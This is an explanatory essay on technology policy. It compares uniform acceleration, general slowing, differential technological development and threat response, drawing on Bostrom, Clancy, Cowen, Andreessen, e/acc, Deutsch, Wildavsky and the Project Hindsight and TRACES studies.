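# Accelerating all technology, or only what answers a specific threat

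## What the policies are and how they differ

Governments, firms and philanthropists decide which research to pay for and which inventions to permit, and those decisions affect how soon new technologies arrive and which arrive first. People who think about technology policy disagree about what to aim for. Some would speed up every field of science and technology because they think progress as a whole is good for people. Others would speed up only selected work, either protective technologies before a danger appears or whatever answers a threat that has already appeared, as governments do in wars and pandemics. Others would slow down all science and technology.

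### How far, how fast and in what order

A policy can change how far technology eventually gets, how fast it moves, and which fields move first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, no policy short of ending research can change which capabilities ever come to exist, and other policies can affect only how fast they arrive and in what order. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* considers the conjecture alongside the record of past bans, which fits it but does not prove it. A 1995 protocol outlawed blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them still appears low, but Sandberg finds no ban that held completely.

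Changing the speed of progress changes when things happen. In Good Ventures' *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example that if better ways of choosing projects made science 10% faster, the world would be about a year ahead after ten years. Paul Christiano gives a more extreme example in an essay on progress quoted in *Differential technological development* (2020). Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make the nineteenth century much more pleasant to live through, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word "advancement" for a change that moves the whole course of progress earlier by a fixed time without changing its shape.

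The order in which technologies are developed is a separate matter. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and argues that the reverse order would have spared the Americas their great epidemics. Some technologies do depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on clear glass. But many fields develop slowly and independently of one another, and their order depends largely on who happened to work on what.

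Public debate tends to reduce the question of which technologies should come first to how fast technology should advance. Stirling (2009), in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity! Pluralising Progress in Innovation, Sustainability and Development*, complained that politicians ask "how fast?" and neglect "which way?", and that they treat anyone who objects to a particular direction as an enemy of technology in general. The same issue comes up in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* Clara Collier suspects that progress enthusiasts think society can only speed technology up or slow it down. Jason Crawford, himself an enthusiast, denies this. He thinks society can and should choose a direction, but that it is hard to know which one.

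Calls for slower technology are ambiguous too. Aird (2021), in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, points out that someone who wants to slow a technology may want it to come after some safeguard, to come in small steps, or to come later so that norms and institutions have more time to form. A reader of the piece gave examples from biotechnology. Cheap desktop DNA printers should wait for good screening of what people order. Gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, should be released gradually so that people can watch what happens. Editing the genes of human embryos might wait for a wide public discussion.

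### Four policies

Uniform acceleration means speeding up every field of science and technology together, without trying to judge which fields are safe. In practice, it works through the institutions that all fields share. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists grants that would do this, such as those for randomised trials inside the government agencies that fund science, new types of research organisation, training for programme managers, and systematic replication of important results. The definition describes an ideal case, because no real programme would speed up every field by exactly the same proportion.

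General slowing reduces the pace of all science and technology, both good and bad. Clancy models it as a one-year pause in all science. A ban on one weapon or a moratorium on one kind of experiment is a targeted policy instead.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined his term "differential technological development" as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and to hasten that of beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies." The aim is to have the protection in place before the harm arrives. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, base their version entirely on relative timing. They distinguish defensive technologies, such as a vaccine, which protects against a virus whoever made the virus; safety technologies, such as carbon capture, which makes an existing power plant less harmful; and substitutes,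 such as a low-emission energy source that replaces the plant. They say the policy requires that someone can anticipate or identify what a technology will do, and that someone can change when it arrives. They judge that both are sometimes possible.

Threat response means speeding up only the work that addresses a threat already identified. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes something close to it as a "just-in-time approach", which he finds tempting because long-range foresight is so hard. This approach would limit effort to imminent problems and those "where we have really strong models". A threat can therefore count as identified before it has hurt anyone. An asteroid known to be on a collision course with Earth would qualify, as would an enemy army massing at the border, but the mere possibility that someone might one day build a new weapon would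 not.

Differential technological development and threat response both select technologies. Differential technological development does so early, based on a forecast that one technique will probably become dangerous and another will probably protect against it, whereas threat response waits until a threat has been observed. Some cases fall between the two. Sandbrink and colleagues argued in the working paper *Differential technology development* (2022) that changing the relative timing of technologies can still help after a harmful one has spread widely. Supporters of clean energy, for example, began promoting it long after fossil fuels were everywhere, but most of the damage they hoped to prevent still lay ahead.

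The labels are recent, but the practice is old. Sandberg traces it to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking cities pointless. Bostrom made his proposal in 2002. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology. In 2019 Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison called for a discipline of "progress studies" in an article that Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019) excerpts, and a movement to understand and speed up progress grew around the idea. "Effective accelerationism", a more combative creed of technological dynamism, followed in 2022. The Foundation for American Innovation names Guillaume Verdon as its founder. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay behind the label "defensive acceleration". Nielsen (2023),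 in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, read the essay as an attempt to combine ideas that people usually set against each other.

### Some terms

Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific but might not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

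The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per year, given survival so far. Clancy derived hazard rates from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with a good record on short-term questions, estimated long-run dangers. The catastrophe here is an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The specialists' median answers imply a risk of about 0.18% a year up to 2030 and 0.35% a year from 2030 to 2050, while the superforecasters' imply 0.04% and 0.06%. A risk of 0.35% a year for twenty years comes to about a 7% chance. Clancy treats the apparent rise over time as weak evidence, since it is mostly smaller than the spread of opinion among the forecasters, and only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity.

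The social return on research is the total benefit to society per unit spent, including benefits the funder doesn't capture. Clancy's preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Part of the return is spillovers, the benefits that research in one field brings to another. For example, work on computers gave every other field a way to control electrical equipment with programs.

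Dual use describes knowledge or equipment that people can use both to protect and to harm. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann thought nearly all technology was like this, with the useful and the harmful so close together that nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs." Lead time is the time from deciding to develop a technology to having it in use. For a new drug, clinical trials and approval alone take nearly ten years on average.

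### One society, before and after a pathogen

Suppose a society has a research budget and knows that engineered pathogens are possible, but has never seen one. Under uniform acceleration, it spends the money on improving science in general, so biology advances along with materials, computing and all other fields. Under general slowing, it cuts the budget or temporarily halts new work. Under differential technological development, it speeds up some technologies and delays others. Bostrom (2002) lists vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics as technologies to speed up, and biological warfare agents as technologies to delay. Collier, in her exchange with Crawford, points to the biologist Kevin Esvelt's more recent projects: security checks on DNA synthesis machines, monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, and germicidal ultraviolet light. Under threat response,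 the society gives none of these defenses special funding and continues ordinary research until a threat appears.

Suppose that, without any policy, small groups become able to use a technique for making deadly viruses in year 10, and broad protection against such viruses arrives in year 15. Suppose also that somebody first uses the technique in year 11 if it is available by then. These dates and the speeds in the table are arbitrary, and only the direction of each effect matters.

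| Policy | Dangerous technique arrives | Protection arrives | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | year 10 | year 15 | 5 |
| Uniform acceleration (all work 10% faster) | year 9.1 | year 13.6 | 4.5 |
| General slowing (all work 10% slower) | year 11.1 | year 16.7 | 5.6 |
| Differential technological development (protection 20% faster, technique 20% slower) | year 12.5 | year 12.5 | 0 |
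| Threat response (protection four times faster from year 11) | year 10 | year 12 | 2 |

Uniform acceleration brings the danger forward by almost a year and shortens the exposed period by about half a year. General slowing postpones the danger but lengthens the exposed period, because it also slows work on the vaccine. The table counts only technology, so it may make slowing look worse than it is. If treaties, inspection and habits of caution develop at a pace that doesn't depend on laboratories, the world will be better prepared for a danger that comes later, a benefit Aird classes under distance from now. A one-year pause of the kind Clancy models would delay both the danger and the vaccine by a year, leaving the exposed period at five years.

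Differential technological development does best in the table because of two assumptions. The first is that the society knew which work was dangerous and which was protective. The second is that it could hold back the dangerous technique without holding back the vaccine, although the two may draw on the same biology. Threat response doesn't require predicting which work will be dangerous, but the pathogen is already loose in one of its two exposed years, and the harm that year depends entirely on the pathogen.

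In year 11 of the example, with no earlier policy in place, the pathogen has appeared, scientists can read its genome, and protection is four years off. Speeding up all of science by 10% would cut the wait to about 3.6 years, which is little help to anyone in danger. Threat response moves people and money from other work to this pathogen, and in the example it cuts the wait to one year. A society that had practised differential technological development would want much the same emergency programme, but it would start with better tools if it had guessed right about what it would need, and it would reserve some effort for the next pathogen. Slowing all research at this point would delay the cure, and a society that exempted the cure would no longer be following a policy of general slowing.

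The example also shows that a society can use the policies in sequence. Emergency researchers draw on existing biological knowledge, so a society might reasonably speed up everything in quiet times and switch to threat response when something goes wrong. Threat response also depends on preparation more than its definition suggests. Somebody has to notice the pathogen, and a network of sensors built before any pathogen appears is a protective technology that somebody chose in advance.

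### What the choice turns on

Much depends on how large the benefits of speed are. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that the world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If each dollar yields $70 of social value, a 10% improvement in what the money buys would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year. With returns that large, anyone who wants to slow science needs a strong reason. Christiano's point about 1800 and 1900 counts against this, at least for people who care mostly about the distant future, because faster progress now may benefit that future only slightly.

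Selective policies also depend on someone being able to identify the useful research. Crawford says he hears far more advocacy of steering in the abstract than analysis of what to do in particular fields, and he worries that without such analysis, this advocacy will turn into calls to slow or halt whole fields. People can also disagree about how to classify a technology. Bostrom (2002) counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Von Neumann thought any separation of useful from harmful subjects would break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be very valuable if artificial intelligence might soon transform society.

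Faster progress could raise or lower total risk. It brings each dangerous technique sooner, but it may also shorten the time that people are exposed before protection exists, as in the table. Total risk depends on how high the hazard rate climbs and for how long, and on whether some dangers would occur on the same date however fast science moved.

The success of threat response depends almost entirely on whether protection can arrive in time. Waiting does little harm if a defence takes one year to develop and the damage builds over ten, and it avoids paying for defences against things that never happen. But a defence that takes ten years to develop will come too late if the damage is done in a month. Bostrom (2002) ruled out waiting for a visible demonstration of an existential danger because the demonstration might itself be the existential catastrophe.

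When a threat is real and present, a government can justify taking scientists off other projects, funding several approaches at once knowing that most will fail, and accepting risks in testing that it would refuse in ordinary times. These measures speed up the work but have drawbacks, including the loss of the research those scientists would otherwise have done.

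## The case that faster progress everywhere is good

The usual argument for uniform acceleration rests on human welfare. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in science and technology has made people's lives much better.
2. The benefits compound, because people use each advance to make the next.
3. Delay therefore costs income and lives.
4. Future progress will benefit people as past progress did.
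5. So society should speed up every field.

Few people dispute the first premise. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen quotes Marian Tupy's observation that someone born in Sumer in 4000 BC would have found the tools and work of England in 1066 quite familiar. Living standards began to climb quickly only in the eighteenth century.

The second premise is easiest to see in numbers.

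| Growth per year | Years for income to double | Income after 100 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 35 | 7.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 19.2 |

If average income is $30,000 today, it will be about $217,000 in a century at 2% growth and about $577,000 at 3%. But nobody knows how to raise a rich country's growth by a whole percentage point, so a smaller increase is more realistic. If all growth comes from research, and speeding up research by a tenth raises growth from 2% to 2.2%, people would be about 10% richer after fifty years than they would otherwise have been, and 22% richer after a hundred. The gap keeps widening only if the speed-up lasts. A single advancement of one year, in Ord's sense, makes people about 2% richer in every later year.

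Delay also causes deaths. Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year and researchers are on course to cure it in 2040. A policy that delays the cure until 2041 would lead to roughly 500,000 more deaths. Supporters of acceleration think governments neglect these deaths because patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify than patients harmed by one. Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" extends this reasoning to all the people who might live on other worlds.

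### What a dollar of research returns

The economists Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, tried to estimate the size of the benefit. This is hard to do by studying single inventions. Competitors copy an invention, which adds to its social value, but the inventor may also take customers from older firms, which benefits the inventor without benefiting society. Later researchers build on the invention in ways that are hard to trace. Jones and Summers therefore studied the economy as a whole, where all these effects are already netted out.

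They imagined that a country stopped all its research for a year. It would save that year's research budget and lose that year's growth in productivity. Growth would then resume from a lower base, so income would be lower in every later year as well. The social return is the value of the lost income divided by the money saved:

return per dollar = (g / r) ÷ s

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less a dollar counts for each year of waiting), and s is research spending as a share of national income. The estimate for the United States uses 1.8% for g, 5% for r and 2.7% for s. An economy that produces $100 a year therefore spends $2.70 on research and gains $1.80 a year from then on. At a 5% discount rate, $1.80 a year forever is worth $36 today, so by this estimate each dollar of research returns about $13 ($36 divided by $2.70).

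The result depends heavily on the discount rate. The same formula gives about 7 at 10% and about 33 at 2%. The formula also assumes that research causes all productivity growth and that the benefits come at once. If they come ten years late, a 5% discount rate cuts the return from 13 to about 8. The return falls further after accounting for the growth that comes from workers learning on the job and the equipment firms have to buy before they can use many new ideas. Other corrections raise it, because income statistics leave out most of the value of longer lives and a country's research also benefits foreigners. Jones and Summers found it hard to get the return below about $4 per dollar under cautious assumptions, and some of their adjustments took it above $20. Clancy's figure of about 70 is higher partly because he counts health as well as income.

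Even the low end of this range is a strong argument for spending more on research in general. But the method gives one number for all research together, so it can't show whether any particular field is worth speeding up.

### Cowen's case for growth within limits

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen makes a philosophical case that society should maximise the rate of sustainable economic growth, subject to "inviolable human rights". Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* sets out his main assumptions: wealth, at least if defined broadly, makes people happier; future happiness counts as much as present happiness; and the right policy is mostly the one with the best consequences, within the limits set by basic rights.

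The argument depends mostly on an assumption about how much the future counts. If the welfare of people a century from now counts fully, the difference between 2% and 3% growth matters more than almost any one-time benefit a government could provide. In the Foresight Institute interview *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen says that anyone who values the future as much as the present will be led to this conclusion. He compares civilisation to a "Crusonia plant", an imaginary crop that keeps growing by itself. However, he applies a zero discount rate to happiness, not to dollars. An extra dollar does less for someone who is already rich, so a person who shares his view might still discount the income of wealthier descendants.

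Cowen wants to maximise "Wealth Plus" rather than national income. Schwarz (2019), in a review of the book, quotes his definition of it as the total value produced over a period, including leisure and a clean environment as well as goods that people buy. According to *Book notes*, a summary of an earlier online version of the book, Cowen also recommends growth as the rule for settling political disputes when people's wishes conflict. The idea is that a policy that makes nearly everyone several times richer will in the end give each side more of what it wants than winning the dispute would.

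A review for the Cato Institute objects that people may not agree on what counts as Wealth Plus. It cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The objection is serious when two policies would produce slightly different mixtures of income, leisure and clean air. It matters less when one path makes people seven times richer in a century and another makes them nineteen times richer, because most ways of weighing those goods would then favour the same path.

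In *Book review* (2019), Noah Smith points out that policies that look good for growth over twenty years may hurt it over two hundred. He argues that this uncertainty works like a discount rate, since it gives people a reason not to sacrifice too much today for a future they may be harming by mistake. He still names scientific progress as one of the few things more likely than not to raise growth in the very long run.

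Cowen's proposal supports uniform acceleration only up to a point, because he wants growth that lasts and a civilisation that becomes more stable as well as richer. A technology that raised incomes for thirty years and then destroyed the society that used it would fail his test. The same reviewer for Cato complains that he leaves "sustainable" largely undefined, although his proposal depends heavily on the term. If a few technologies threaten to end growth altogether, Cowen's principle is a reason to treat them differently.

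### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen is less cautious. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He credits high-yield crops with solving starvation, electric light with solving darkness and vaccines with solving pandemics, and concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused. He writes that slowing artificial intelligence "will cost lives" and calls the deaths it could have prevented a form of murder.

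Andreessen's best evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. The rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices and better products. If so, firms gain much less from innovating than society does, which is a good argument for subsidising research. Andreessen also takes the figure as proof that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", but it only describes how a technology's economic gains are divided and leaves out harm to people outside the market. The maker of a pesticide may keep 2% of the gains and leave 98% to farmers and shoppers while the pesticide poisons a river.

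The charge of murder has the same gap. It counts the people a faster technology would save and leaves out anyone it would kill.

Some of Andreessen's reasons don't support speeding up everything. He wants the United States and its allies to stay technologically strong because he thinks weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. That benefit comes from being ahead, and no country gets further ahead if all of them speed up equally. He also uses Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack the knowledge that buyers and sellers have, and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks general progress is the best preparation for unforeseen dangers. Both ideas bear on whether anyone can tell in advance which research will be useful.

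### Growth as a goal in itself

The founding texts of effective accelerationism ("e/acc") contain a different kind of argument. Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics, announced the movement under the name "Beff Jezos" in a May 2022 tweet, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that it grew out of online conversations in which he and his friends mocked AI safety advocates and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). He thought they wanted to control other people's lives and that this held civilisation back.

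*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the movement's founders, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter reorganises itself when energy flows through it. In their reading, matter tends towards arrangements that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Life is such an arrangement because it copies itself. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, and capitalism does the same for whole societies. The founders conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help this process along. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life and expect intelligence to move into machines in order to spread through space.

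Someone could accept all of the physics and still ask why people should want what the universe tends towards. A reader of the post asked the founders to imagine a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body's nutrients are due to return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that is no reason to let the patient die. The physics is also in some tension with the call to action. Studio Dirt quotes another e/acc manifesto's claim that technocapital, the combined force of technology and markets, "cannot be stopped", in which case it hardly needs supporters. A supporter could answer that people can still make it arrive sooner, but would then need another reason to think sooner is better.

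The welfare argument and the e/acc argument lead to different conclusions when people want something other than growth. Smith draws this contrast in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He favours technology because it gives people more choice. People have used that choice to have fewer children, and he accepts it if the world's population shrinks as a result. Andreessen wants 50 billion people or more. Someone who thinks growth is good in itself would have to count a small, contented and slowly growing society as a failure, even if everyone in it freely chose to live that way.

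Machines that used enormous amounts of energy and felt nothing would be a harder case. The founders say such "zombie" intelligence is not a worry because conscious minds would outcompete it, but they offer no evidence that consciousness is a competitive advantage. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years, apparently without it. A commenter on *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* thinks the movement has mistaken a proxy for a goal. People first valued growth because it usually brought things they cared about, and some then pursued it at the expense of those things.

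Defenders can make the view far more plausible by valuing conscious life, in people or in machines, and treating energy use only as a means to it. A comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* points out that Verdon doesn't expect machines to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The commenter adds that people who trust markets to steer technology well will worry less about where it leads. The argument is again about welfare, but for a wider group of minds, so acceleration is good only if it leads to more conscious life or better lives.

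Andreessen's view falls between these positions. He lists Beff Jezos first among his "patron saints" and takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, but he insists that the machine benefits people. He says that everything good is "downstream of growth", meaning that growth causes good things.

The founders of e/acc also make a practical argument that regulators work with crude models of a complicated society and tend to suppress variety, while competition keeps many approaches alive and lets the best ones spread. They cite Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster the more its members vary in fitness. This is a good reason to allow many experiments whose failures stay small, but it doesn't apply to a failure that kills everyone, because no one would be left to try another approach.

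### Average benefits and particular fields

The average return on research can be high even if some research is harmful. Suppose a society divides its research budget equally among ten fields. Nine of them return $15 for every dollar spent, and the tenth does $5 of damage per dollar. The average return is still $13, about what Jones and Summers found. Uniform acceleration would speed up the tenth field along with the others.

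Supporters can fairly reply that speeding up all ten fields is still far better than speeding up none or slowing them all. The example shows only that leaving out the tenth field would be better, provided someone can tell which one it is. The next dollar of research probably does less good than the average dollar, because funders tend to pick the most promising projects first. But this doesn't help opponents much, since even a third of the average return would be more than $4.

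The fourth premise, that future progress will be like past progress, is weaker because growth statistics come from societies that survived. A technology with a small chance of ending civilisation could look excellent in those statistics until it did, so estimates of the risk have to come from other evidence.

Governments also steered some past progress by testing medicines before sale, taking lead out of petrol and phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The record therefore shows the benefits of partly steered progress, not of accelerating every technology equally. Andreessen would say that steering made things worse, and he calls the failure to build more nuclear power stations perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He may be right about nuclear power, and removing lead from petrol may still have been right, but holding both views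 requires judging technologies one at a time.

### Who gains

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023) challenges the assumption that technology's benefits reach most people automatically. In early industrial Britain, they argue, textile factories made a few people rich but did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years, and working hours grew longer. In the American South, the cotton gin made cotton much more profitable and led planters to expand slavery. The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy* criticises Andreessen's history on similar grounds. Europeans used ships, guns and telegraphs to conquer other societies, and industrialisation relied on cheap labour and captive markets abroad.

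Andreessen answers that wages follow productivity, so technology raises them. Economists generally expect employers to pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more worker would add. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that marginal productivity can fall while average productivity rises. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people and then installs robots that let 20 people ship twice as much as the 100 did. Output per worker is ten times higher, but a twenty-first worker might add almost nothing. Wages rise if technology gives people new and valuable tasks, or if workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

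Cowen concedes that growth has often been unfair and that its benefits can take decades or more to reach the poor, but he thinks they do reach them, and history mostly supports him. However, textile workers who died before the benefits arrived did not gain from their great-grandchildren's higher wages. Cowen gives the present and future equal weight, so large later gains can outweigh such losses. His limit on violating rights would rule out slavery, but probably not a century of low pay.

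A government could answer this objection without slowing progress, by speeding up everything and sharing the proceeds through taxes. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that the winners will share unless other people have the power to make them. They would also favour some technologies over others, steering research towards tools that make workers more useful and away from tools that merely replace them.

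### Whether a policy with exceptions is still uniform

In a 2024 debate, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, asked Verdon about extreme cases, such as a device that could set off the collapse of the vacuum and destroy everything the collapse reached. After some resistance, Verdon agreed that people might need to ban some technologies. Leahy then argued that a society that keeps gambling with its survival, and has no plan to stop or improve the odds, will eventually lose. If each gamble carried a 1% chance of ruin, the society would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. Verdon said he had no objection to better policy and institutions but thought it was far too early to restrict AI. When Leahy asked how anyone would know that the time had come, Verdon didn't offer a test.

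In effect, he would speed everything up until a danger is plain and switch to threat response then.

Uniform acceleration strictly allows no exceptions, but a government that banned only an imaginary doomsday device and sped up everything else would in practice be following that policy. The share of research exempted is a poor measure of how close a policy is to uniform acceleration, though. If nearly all the danger came from 1% of research, a policy that exempted that 1% would look almost uniform in the budget but affect risk very differently from one that sped up everything.

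Most people who call for faster progress everywhere could accept a weaker principle, that society should speed up any technology unless there is good evidence that it is too dangerous. Supporters of differential technological development could accept much the same wording, but they would ask for less evidence before slowing a technology down and would expect to find more technologies that are too dangerous. Once Verdon agrees that people could recognise even one technology as too dangerous to build, he can no longer argue that such judgements are impossible, only that people will seldom get them right.

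## Whether useful research can be chosen in advance

A society that wants to leave out its one harmful field in ten has to know which field that is, and a society that wants to favour the research it will need most has to know what it will need. Many supporters of uniform acceleration think nobody knows either thing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the most serious dangers ahead are ones nobody can foresee.
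2. Nobody can tell in advance which research will supply the knowledge to meet them.
3. General knowledge and wealth help against almost any danger.
4. So society should speed up every field instead of picking favourites.

### Deutsch and Wildavsky

David Deutsch makes the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from the idea that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance can stop people from doing it. This idea is described as the core of the book in a reader's notes on sive.rs. On Deutsch's view, a civilisation that dies of plague does so because it did not learn enough in time.

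Deutsch also makes a logical point, using the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. A lot could happen in that year, and the prisoner might think of a way to escape. He can't know today what that new idea would be, so he shouldn't plan as if he will never have it. *The Principle of Optimism* repeats this step. Similarly, nobody can take precautions against a danger that nobody has thought of. Deutsch concludes that society needs to be able to solve problems after they appear. That ability comes from knowledge and from wealth, by which he means the range of physical changes people can bring about. A society that slows down will have less of both when an unforeseen danger appears.

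The logical point is sound, but people who don't know an answer may still have a fair idea of where to look for it. The prisoner can't know which plan he will eventually think of, but he has good reason to study the guards' routine and little reason to study the stars.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion from the study of risk. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, and Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and recovering from them. Wildavsky thought anticipation makes sense when people know both what is coming and what to do about it. Otherwise, they will spend much of their money preventing the wrong things and won't have it when the real danger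 arrives.

Wildavsky values wealth for the same reason Deutsch does. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that admires Wildavsky, reports his view that many serious risks, perhaps most, are surprises, and that greater wealth helps people cope with them. He also thought that trying to limit every danger could cause deaths because, as Contemporary Thinkers explains, it leaves society with less money for things like advanced medical treatment.

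In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month one of magnitude 8.8, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed roughly 500 in Chile, a much richer country. Part of the difference was luck, because the Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital and the Chilean one began offshore. But Chile also had strict building codes, adopted because people there knew large earthquakes would come. Wealth helped Chile build to those codes, but somebody had to anticipate the danger before the money could do much good.

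According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Wildavsky's resilient society waits until a danger appears before committing to a response. He is therefore recommending general growth until then and something like threat response afterwards, which isn't quite uniform acceleration. In *Searching for Safety*, he also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

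### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Historians can partly check the claim that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. They can trace a successful technology back to the work that made it possible and ask whether the people who did or funded that work had anything like the eventual use in mind.

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense tried to find out what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it spent on scientific and technical research between 1945 and 1963. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers twenty weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a cargo aircraft, a howitzer, a night-vision scope and two nuclear warheads. Teams of scientists and engineers looked in each for technology that its predecessor had lacked. They then used documents and interviews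 to trace that technology back to the people who first had the idea and tested it. They called each such step an "event" and collected 710, all since the Second World War.

Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, published a summary in 1967. He reported that nearly 95% of the 710 events came from work that answered a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research done simply to extend knowledge. When basic research ended up in a weapon, it took about nine years if someone had done it to solve an assigned problem, and sometimes twenty or more if not.

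These results seem to show that useful research can be chosen in advance, because the military knew what it needed, paid for it and got it.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them. About 70% of the key events behind these innovations were "nonmission" research, done for knowledge without special regard to its use. Another 20% were research for a particular application, and 10% were development.

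The two studies disagree partly because they looked back over different lengths of time. Hindsight looked back only to 1945. The first Polaris missiles entered service in 1960, so the team studying them could cover only fifteen years, less time than some undirected research took to reach a weapon. TRACES had no cut-off, and much of the research it found was old.

| Years before the innovation | Nonmission events that had already happened | Mission-oriented events that had already happened |
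|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Applying a twenty-year limit to the TRACES innovations gives a rough idea of how much the cut-off matters. Out of every 100 events, the limit would have kept 21 of the 70 nonmission ones, about 12 of the 20 mission-oriented ones and perhaps all 10 of the development ones. The nonmission share would have fallen from 70% to about half, which is still far above 0.3%, so the cut-off can't be the whole explanation.

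Another reason is that the Hindsight teams counted only what was new since the previous weapon. A radar depends on Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, but so did the radar before it, so the teams didn't count Maxwell's work. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering knew this. It wrote in its report that undirected science reached weapons mainly through the education of engineers, and that people ignorant of wave mechanics were hardly likely to have invented the transistor. The TRACES researchers mostly chose innovations with no close predecessor, where one would expect recent science to matter most.

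The researchers also sorted and counted events differently. Each TRACES team classified its own events without much of a common rule, and the same experiment can look undirected to the physicist who did it and directed to the agency that paid for it. The Hindsight totals give the transistor no more weight than a better bearing. According to an essay from BBVA OpenMind, the benefits of science are extraordinarily difficult to calculate, though its costs are fairly easy. Counting events avoids that difficulty only by ignoring how much each event was worth.

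Both agencies had an interest in the answer, and both studied only successes, which is a serious problem for anyone using the results to decide what to fund. A funder needs to know how often each kind of research succeeds, but these studies give the share of successes that came from each kind. That share could be high for undirected research simply because many people were doing it, or low because the agency had funded very little of it.

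At least three of the twenty projects in Hindsight, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft, began after somebody had wrongly assured the government that all the necessary knowledge was in hand. About 41% of the events behind Lance happened after its development had started, and for the second version of Minuteman the figure was 60%. So engineers who knew exactly which weapon they wanted could not list the research they would need to build it.

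But 67% of all the events happened before anyone had designed the system in which they were eventually used, so at most a third of the work could have been a response to problems that came up during design and development. When an organisation pays for research only to solve immediate problems, the Office calls its strategy "reaction", which is close to threat response. The Office contrasts this with the "forward-looking" strategy that the Department had in effect been following.

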